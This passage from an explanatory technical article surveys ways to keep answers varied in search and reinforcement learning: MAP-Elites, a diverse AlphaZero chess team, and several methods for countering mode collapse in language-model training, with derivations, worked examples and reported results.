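2. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a slightly altered copy of its solution.
3. Test the copy and find its cell.
4. Store the copy if that cell is empty or if it performs better than the current occupant. Return to step 2.

For the depot robot, the feature could be the number of days on A in a ten-day plan, which gives 11 cells, from 0 to 10. The search keeps the best plan for each number, and an owner who wants 70% of days on A takes the plan in cell 7. The owner never has to write this goal as a reward, because the search compares plans only within the same cell.

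Mouret and Clune measure diversity by coverage, the share of fillable cells that a run fills. Reliability is the average, over all fillable cells, of the quality of the run's solution divided by the best quality any method has found in that cell, with empty cells counted as zero. Precision is the same average over filled cells only. If a run fills two of four fillable cells, matching the best known quality in one and reaching 80% of it in the other, its coverage is 0.5, its reliability 0.45 and its precision 0.9.

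Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel "retina". The features were the networks' wiring cost and how far they divided into modules. Across 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites beat random sampling, a standard evolutionary algorithm and an earlier diversity method on coverage, reliability, precision and the single best solution. It found better single solutions even though the standard algorithm searched only for those, because the problem has many dead ends and a varied collection offers more ways around them. Mouret and Clune call these data preliminary.

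The main drawback is the number of evaluations required. With ten intervals per feature, two features give 100 cells and six give a million. In *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) acknowledge that MAP-Elites needs many evaluations and try to reduce the number by using what good solutions have in common.

### A team of chess players

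*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) tested whether diversity helps an agent that is already very strong. It turned the game-playing program AlphaZero into a team of ten chess players that share one network and differ only in their label. Player 0 trains only to win. The others also receive DOMiNO's diversity reward with a desired distance, using features that record each piece's position and whether castling is still possible. The team plays as many training games in total as the single AlphaZero it is compared with.

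The players developed different styles. One preferred to bring out its king's bishop on the long diagonal, and others castled at different times. Across 3,233 opening positions, the team chose an average of 1.26 distinct moves per position when each player did almost no searching, 2.45 with 400 simulated continuations per move, and 1.65 with 100,000. Training had used 400, so the diversity may be partly specific to that amount of search. Stronger play may also leave fewer good moves to choose from.

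The main test was hard puzzles. With a reduced training setup, a single AlphaZero solved 3.64% of a set that included Penrose positions, which are blocked positions that humans recognise as draws but computers typically misjudge. When its training games could start from those positions, it solved 96.23%. So the program can learn to solve the puzzles, but its usual training games don't prepare it for them. A team of programs trained on different kinds of position might do better.

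To solve a puzzle, each player searches separately, and a rule picks one player's move using the search statistics but not the solution. The table shows how much the team gains over player 0 with the full training setup and 100 million simulations per position.

| Puzzle set | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| STS | 0.39 |
| Challenge | 0 |
| Penrose | −0.61 |
| Hard Talkchess | 9.16 |
| Lichess | 1.67 |

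The loss on the Penrose set is within the margin of error, and the gain is clear on only one of the five sets. Scores are considerably higher if a puzzle counts as solved when any player on the team solves it, because the selection rule often fails to choose the right answer.

A team of ten players gets ten attempts at each puzzle, so it might do better than a single player even without diversity. Zahavy and colleagues tested this on the Lichess puzzles, using the reduced setup, and gave player 0 as many separate searches as the team had players. The diverse team did better at every team size and search budget. Training AlphaZero several times from different random starts also produced useful variety, but each extra copy required another full training run.

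In matches from 74 unbalanced openings, the team was 50 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero, which corresponds to scoring 57% instead of 50%. Player 0 alone accounted for 30 of those points, apparently because it had trained against more varied opponents. The other 20 came from choosing the best player for each opening. The researchers based that choice on hundreds of other games against AlphaZero from the same position, and such results wouldn't be available for a new opponent.

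## Keeping many good answers when training language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so writing an answer is a sequence of decisions. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and a score usually arrives only once the answer is complete. The score may come from a program that checks the answer or from a second model that predicts people's preferences. Training on such scores tends to make models more accurate but less varied, which is a form of mode collapse. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) describes a common symptom, in which a single attempt succeeds more often than before training but a batch of many attempts is often less likely to contain a success.

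Only one sequence of tokens leads to each text, so a policy amounts to a probability $\pi(y)$ for every complete answer $y$. Expected reward is linear in these probabilities. If two correct answers both earn a reward of 1, every split of probability between them gives the same expected reward, as with the two equally rewarded roads at the depot. Developers often add a penalty for moving from the reference model, which breaks the tie.

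### The best policy under a KL penalty

Let $R(y)$ be the reward for answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. The objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)R(y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

To find its maximum, define

$$G(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

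Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
J(\pi) &= -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \frac{R(y)}{\beta}\Big] \\
&= -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{Z\,G(y)} \\
&= -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,G) + \beta\ln Z.
\end{aligned}
$$

The last term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = G$, so $G$ is the unique optimum. Training with a KL penalty is therefore a way of matching a target distribution, even though nobody has written the target down. Dividing $G(y_1)$ by $G(y_2)$ removes $Z$ and gives the relative probability of any two answers:

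$$\frac{G(y_1)}{G(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(R(y_1)-R(y_2))/\beta}.$$

Suppose a question has two correct answers, which the reference model gives with probabilities 0.09 and 0.01. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. The optimum is then as follows:

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
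| Reference model | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 40.6% | 4.5% | 54.9% |
| 0.23 | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 10% | 0.04% |

The correct answers stay in a 9 to 1 ratio for every $\beta$. Dymetman proves that, as $\beta$ shrinks, the optimum for right-or-wrong rewards approaches the reference model restricted to its correct answers. He also solves for the $\beta$ that produces a chosen success rate. To reach 90%, a model that starts at 10% needs a $\beta$ of about 0.23 and one that starts at 50% needs about 0.45, so the same $\beta$ gives different success rates for different models.

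Small differences in reward have a much larger effect. If two answers have equal reference probabilities but rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, then at $\beta = 0.01$ the better one is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely.

If the depot's reference robot tosses a fair coin, the KL penalty works like the action-entropy bonus in maximum-entropy imitation, so a fixed reward can again make the 70:30 split the only optimum. But at $\beta = 0.01$ the split is very sensitive to errors in the reward. It requires the reward for road A to be only 0.0085 higher than for road B, and if the owner sets A's reward 0.01 too high, the robot takes A on 86% of days.

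### Collapse as the correct solution

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude from these ratios that collapse is often the correct solution of the objective. They call a target multimodal if every high-reward answer has high probability under it. Typical settings don't produce such a target. If rewards are graded and $\beta$ is small, nearly all the probability goes to the top answer. If rewards are equal, an answer that the reference model rarely gives stays rare relative to the others. In both cases the target lacks variety, so more exploration or a better optimiser can't restore it.

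Two answers with unequal rewards and unequal reference probabilities are equally likely under the optimum at only one value of $\beta$. In one example, the first answer has a reward of 0.75 and a natural-log reference probability of −4.05, and the second has a reward of 1.0 and a natural-log reference probability of −5.95. They are equally likely at $\beta = 0.25/1.90 \approx 0.13$. The optimum favours the second answer when $\beta$ is smaller than this and the first when it is larger.

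Adding an entropy bonus of weight $\eta$ raises the reference probabilities to the power $\beta/(\beta+\eta)$ and divides the rewards by $\beta+\eta$ instead of $\beta$. With $\eta = \beta$, the 9:1 ratio becomes 3:1. But the bonus also flattens the distribution over wrong answers, which usually far outnumber the right ones.

Reversing the KL penalty, so that it measures the divergence from the reference model to the policy, changes the optimum to

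$$G_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - R(y)},$$

where the constant $\Lambda$ makes the probabilities add to 1. Equally rewarded answers again keep their reference proportions. For two answers with reference probabilities of 0.5 and rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the formula at $\beta = 0.01$ gives about 20 to 1. That is still a strong preference for one answer, but it is a thousand times weaker than under the usual penalty.

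The argument explains collapse well when rewards differ. When rewards are equal, the optimum keeps correct answers in the same proportions as the reference model, so the argument explains only why training leaves an existing imbalance in place. One of GX-Chen and colleagues' own experiments shows a stronger effect. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with about 3 billion parameters, for a random integer that was either 1 or 2, and gave either answer a reward of 1. Across several values of $\beta$ and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with a single answer, in most cases 1, which the reference model favours. The optimum contains both answers, so it cannot explain why any run ended with only 2.

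### Raising the reward of rare answers

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward so that all good answers are equally likely at the optimum. The designer sets a threshold $\tau$ for a good answer. In each batch, the algorithm picks as an anchor $z$ the good answer with the highest reference probability. It then replaces the reward of every good answer $y$ with

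$$\bar R(y) = R(z) + \beta\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

and leaves other rewards alone. For reference probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01 and $\beta = 0.01$, the rare answer earns $1 + 0.01\ln 9 = 1.022$, which is just enough to equalise the two. In the example with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, a threshold of 0.9 gives both answers the same reward, so the designer gives up any preference for the better one.

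In the test with the integers 1 and 2, many MARA runs produced both at nearly equal rates while still using the required format. A second test trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended requests, with a separate model supplying the reward. The researchers added MARA to RLOO, an ordinary training algorithm.

| Model | Training reward | Reward from a different scorer | Varied wording | Varied meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
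|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, reversed penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The "wording" column compares short runs of words, and the "meaning" column compares numerical representations of whole answers. All the trained models vary more in wording than the reference model but less in meaning. MARA lost little training reward and scored better with the second scorer, but it did not recover the lost variety of meaning. One likely reason is that the formula treats every text as a separate answer. If one solution has a hundred acceptable phrasings and another has one, giving each text equal probability makes the first solution a hundred times as likely as the second.

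### Updates that favour common answers

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the training updates rather than the target. They treat each final outcome $i$ as a single choice with a score $z_i$ and probability $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. Let $a_i = r_i - \sum_k p_k r_k$ be the outcome's advantage, its reward minus the current average. The gradient of expected reward with respect to $z_i$ is $p_i a_i$, because the model samples outcome $i$ with probability $p_i$ and learns from it that often. Following this gradient gives

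$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more common one gets the larger update, which makes it even more common. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable even when rewards are equal, and that entropy bonuses and KL penalties can only delay it.

Both conclusions go too far. If all rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the equation gives no drift. The feedback occurs only when some outcomes are worse than others, but it can then be powerful. Suppose training starts with probabilities of 9% and 1% on two correct answers and 90% on a single wrong one. If training follows the equation exactly, the ratio between the correct answers rises from 9:1 to about 240:1 by the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%.

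A KL penalty replaces each reward $r_i$ with $r_i - \beta\ln(p_i/\pi_{\text{ref}}(i))$, which grows as an outcome becomes rarer than it was in the reference model. At the optimum $G$ all the resulting advantages are zero, so the ratio settles at 9:1 instead of collapsing. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that this optimum is unique and gives every answer some probability, provided the reference model does. This is a weak guarantee of variety, since even an answer with one chance in 22,000 has some probability. The penalty can also act too slowly to matter. In the example above, when the ratio reaches 240:1, a penalty with $\beta = 0.01$ slows its growth by only about a tenth, so a developer who stops training there gets a collapsed model even though the optimum is not collapsed.

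So the model's answers may be much more concentrated during training, which Sinha and colleagues' equation describes, than at the optimum, where training would end. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that right-or-wrong rewards do not themselves favour concentration, but that once a solution is rare, the model seldom samples it and so seldom learns from it.

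Dymetman adds a third cause, a model that cannot represent the target. His toy model writes three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and an answer is correct if the first and last tokens match. The model chooses each token from the previous one alone, so it has no access to the first token when it chooses the last, and this limit makes variety conflict with accuracy. At $\beta = 0.2$, 97% of its probability went to the three answers that repeat one token throughout. At $\beta = 0.1$, 97% went to just one of them. Another setting of the same model stayed much closer to the full set of correct answers, but it was right only 39% of the time.

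### Dividing by the probability

Sinha and colleagues remove the feedback by dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, $\tilde r_i = r_i/p_i$. Training has to treat the $p_i$ in the denominator as a fixed number, because otherwise the expected scaled reward would be $\sum_i p_i (r_i/p_i) = \sum_i r_i$ whatever the policy did. The scores then change at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = r_i - p_i\sum_k r_k,$$

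which is zero when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. At the depot, a reward of 7 for road A and 3 for road B now gives exactly the 70:30 split. This is another case of a reward that changes during training. The same updates follow from maximising $\sum_i r_i\ln p_i$, which is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the reward-proportional target to the policy.

Targets that make an answer's probability proportional to its reward can give weaker answers a lot of probability. Two answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 split the probability 53:47. A thousand answers with a reward of 0.01 each together get ten times the probability of one answer with a reward of 1, so the designer should give bad answers a reward of exactly zero.

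In practice the probabilities are unknown, so the researchers estimate them from the samples that GRPO already draws. GRPO is a common algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Their version, IPS-GRPO, estimates an outcome's probability from its frequency in the group, then divides by that estimate or by a floor $\varepsilon$, whichever is larger.

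They first tested it on a grid with several equally good regions and measured the distance between the final distribution and the target. In two dimensions the distance was 0.028 for GRPO and 0.003 for IPS-GRPO. These figures look like averages over the grid's cells, because GRPO put most of its probability on one of four equal regions, which would make the sum of the differences at least 0.5. The relative improvement is still informative, and it was 89% in two dimensions but only 29% in four, where the distance was 0.00052 for GRPO and 0.00037 for IPS-GRPO.

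The second test used HypoSpace, a set of puzzles in which several hypotheses fit the same evidence and the full list of valid ones is known. After training Gemma-3 4B, a small open model, the researchers counted what share of the valid hypotheses its samples recovered. (FlowRL is a method based on generative flow networks, explained below.)

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Logical expressions |
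|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These are large gains in distinct solutions, not just distinct wordings, but they depend on the settings. The 43.9% for causal graphs is the best result from 15 combinations of group size and floor. The worst was 17.6%, barely above GRPO.

The third test, designing drug-like molecules, is harder to interpret. On the SYNTH task, IPS-GRPO found 1,580 molecules above the stricter quality threshold, compared with 418 for the standard method, REINVENT. But when GX-Chen and colleagues ran REINVENT on a task with the same name and threshold, it found 1,614, and MARA found 1,796. The two groups' set-ups may differ, but much of IPS-GRPO's apparent advantage could come from a weak baseline run.

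### Generative flow networks and FlowRL

Sampling in proportion to reward was already the aim of generative flow networks, or GFlowNets. One can picture water entering at the empty text and dividing at every token, so that the amount reaching each complete answer equals its reward. The flow through a partial text $s$ is then the sum of the flows through its continuations, and the policy moves from $s$ to $s'$ with probability

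$$P(s' \mid s) = \frac{F(s')}{F(s)}.$$

If the answers that begin with one word have a total reward of 7 and those that begin with another have 3, the network chooses the first word 70% of the time. Multiplying these fractions along a path cancels every intermediate flow and leaves $\pi(y) = R(y)/Z$, where $Z$ is the total flow. Training can enforce this by reducing the squared error

$$\big(\ln Z + \ln\pi(y) - \ln R(y)\big)^2,$$

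with $Z$ as an extra learned number. When several paths lead to the same object, as when a program assembles a molecule in different orders, the network also needs a rule for dividing the object's flow among those paths. Text does not need this rule, because each text has one path.

In 2025, Zhu and colleagues applied the idea to language models with FlowRL. According to *Beyond Mode Collapse*, FlowRL learns $Z$ and trains the model to give each answer $y$ a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)/\alpha}$. The exponential again turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. At a temperature $\alpha$ of 0.01, an answer with a reward of 1.0 would be about 22,000 times as likely as one with a reward of 0.9, so the variety of answers depends on the temperature.

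*Beyond Mode Collapse* criticises FlowRL for still minimising the KL divergence from policy to target, and blames this for collapse. That direction matters only when the model can't represent the target. In the HypoSpace results above, FlowRL recovered fewer hypotheses than GRPO in two of the three domains, and it did no better than GRPO in the grid test. The grid result is surprising because FlowRL's error is zero only at the intended distribution. Both comparisons come from researchers proposing a rival method, so they may understate what a well-tuned FlowRL can do.

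### Targets for groups, sets and categories

*Beyond Mode Collapse* proposes its own method, DMPO, which avoids the global sum $Z$ by working within each group of sampled answers. It proceeds as follows:

1. Sample a group of answers to one prompt and score them.
2. Give each answer a target share proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, so that the shares in the group add to 1.
3. Compute the model's own shares from the average log-probability per token, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage.
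4. Add the squared difference between the two sets of shares to the usual GRPO loss.

The best temperatures were between 0.8 and 1.2. At a temperature of $\alpha = 1$, rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 give target shares of 52.5% and 47.5%, so the high temperature makes the target varied whichever divergence is used.

The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on hard optimisation problems such as finding short tours. They scored each solution by its quality relative to that of a standard solver, counting invalid solutions as zero. On problems with images, DMPO scored 43.1% and GRPO 38.4%. On six mathematics benchmarks, DMPO's average accuracy was 44.5% and GRPO's was 42.5%. DMPO's answers were better on average, but these scores do not measure how varied the answers were. DMPO's token choices even had lower entropy than GRPO's, which the researchers interpret as confident reasoning.

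*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) rewards a set of answers for differing from one another. Its method, MoDA, puts a role number in the prompt and generates one answer under each of six roles, much as skill-discovery methods give one network several labels. An answer's diversity reward is its distance in meaning from the nearest other answer in the set. Only answers that pass a quality threshold earn this reward, because the model could otherwise earn it with irrelevant or garbled text. The threshold is based on how five answers from the original model score on the same prompt.

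The base model was Qwen3-8B. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, it named 18 different shades before training and 40 afterwards. On four tasks in scientific ideation and creative writing, the average difference in meaning between its answers rose by 155%, while average accuracy on seven general benchmarks rose by 10.3 percentage points. MoDA trains on a similar measure of difference in meaning, so some of that increase was to be expected. A second measure, based on entropy, rose by 94%.

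A developer may instead want fixed proportions, such as 70% of proofs by one method and 30% by another. The formula for $G$ shows how to set the rewards. Let $q(c)$ be the wanted share of category $c$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(c)$ its share among the reference model's correct answers. Adding

$$\beta\ln\frac{q(c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c)}$$

to the reward of every correct answer in the category gives the categories their wanted shares among correct answers at the optimum, and leaves the proportions within each category unchanged. If the reference split is 90:10 and $\beta = 0.01$, the additions are −0.0025 and 0.011.

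Noise in the reward can easily hide such small corrections. A more robust method is to reward each correct answer with $q(c)/p(c)$, where $p(c)$ is the category's current share of all answers, because this reward rises whenever a category falls behind. With either method, the developer needs a reliable way to sort answers into categories.

### Counting solutions

Many diversity scores can rise when a model merely rewords the same answer. d'Aliberti and colleagues avoid this with ModeBench, a set of problems in graph colouring, arithmetic, Python, algebra and constrained planning. A program checks each answer and identifies which solution it gives, regardless of wording.

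Counting the distinct correct solutions in a batch can still mislead, because a more accurate model finds more of them. Suppose one model is right 20% of the time and divides its correct answers evenly between two solutions. Another is always right but gives the same solution 97% of the time. In eight attempts, the first finds 1.14 distinct solutions on average and the second 1.22. ModeBench therefore measures the chance that two correct answers are different solutions,

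$$1 - \sum_c q_c^2,$$

where $q_c$ is the share of solution $c$ among the correct answers. This is 0.50 for the first model and 0.06 for the second.

By this measure, the answers of leading commercial models are very concentrated. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, was correct in all 1,024 attempts at 128 graph-colouring problems, but its eight attempts at each problem produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. More attempts helped little, and on Python problems with several hundred possible solutions, 512 attempts found between one and four. These results do not show whether reward training caused the concentration, because the researchers could not test the same models before that training. They could make this comparison for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, which they trained with three algorithms in five domains. Diversity fell in 14 of the 15 cases, and the number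 of Python problems that the model solved in more than one way dropped from 73 of 128 to as few as 22.

Their remedy is to store one example of each solution the first time the model finds it, then keep training on the stored examples with equal weight. For a prompt with stored set $B$, the added loss is

$$-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{e\in B}\frac{\ln\pi(e)}{|e|},$$

where $|e|$ is the length of the example in tokens. A solution that the model found once gets as much practice as one it found a thousand times. This works against the feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe, because a stored solution no longer has to appear in new samples for the model to learn from it.

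Compared with a version of GRPO, this replay nearly doubled both Qwen2.5-0.5B's chance of at least one success in eight attempts and its effective number of solutions. Replay adds training steps, which could explain the higher success rate. A control that replayed solutions in proportion to how often the model had found them was about as accurate overall but produced less varied solutions, so the equal weights account for the added variety.

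The researchers also tried KL penalties of different strengths. Averaged across the three domains where they could compare the two methods, a penalty strong enough to match replay's diversity gave a lower success rate than replay. But in Python and planning the penalty did better, because the reference model already used many solutions there. This fits the formula for $G$, which can preserve variety in the reference model but cannot add to it when rewards are equal.

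### When one answer is wanted

Variety is not always an improvement. *Forty Shades of Blue* gives the example of someone asking for Albert Einstein's birthday, which has only one correct answer. d'Aliberti and colleagues warn that even when several answers are correct, an unusual one may pass the checker and still be risky or costly. If an answer with a reward of 0.9 really is worse than one with a reward of 1.0, a user who will see only one answer should get the better one.

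That last argument depends on how accurate the reward is. At $\beta = 0.01$, an error of 0.05 in the reward changes the odds between two answers by a factor of $e^5$, or about 150. A program that checks a date may well avoid errors of this size, but a model that predicts which poem people will prefer probably doesn't. When such a model supplies the reward, concentrating probability on a few answers may only reflect its mistakes.

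Alternatives are also useful when circumstances change. D'Aliberti and colleagues took sets of eight answers and then removed an option from the problem, such as one colour or one ingredient. In all five domains, the sets from models trained with replay were more likely to contain an answer that still worked.

MoDA produces varied answers when the prompt contains role numbers and behaves like an ordinary model when it does not, so a developer can use the same model for factual questions by leaving the role numbers out.
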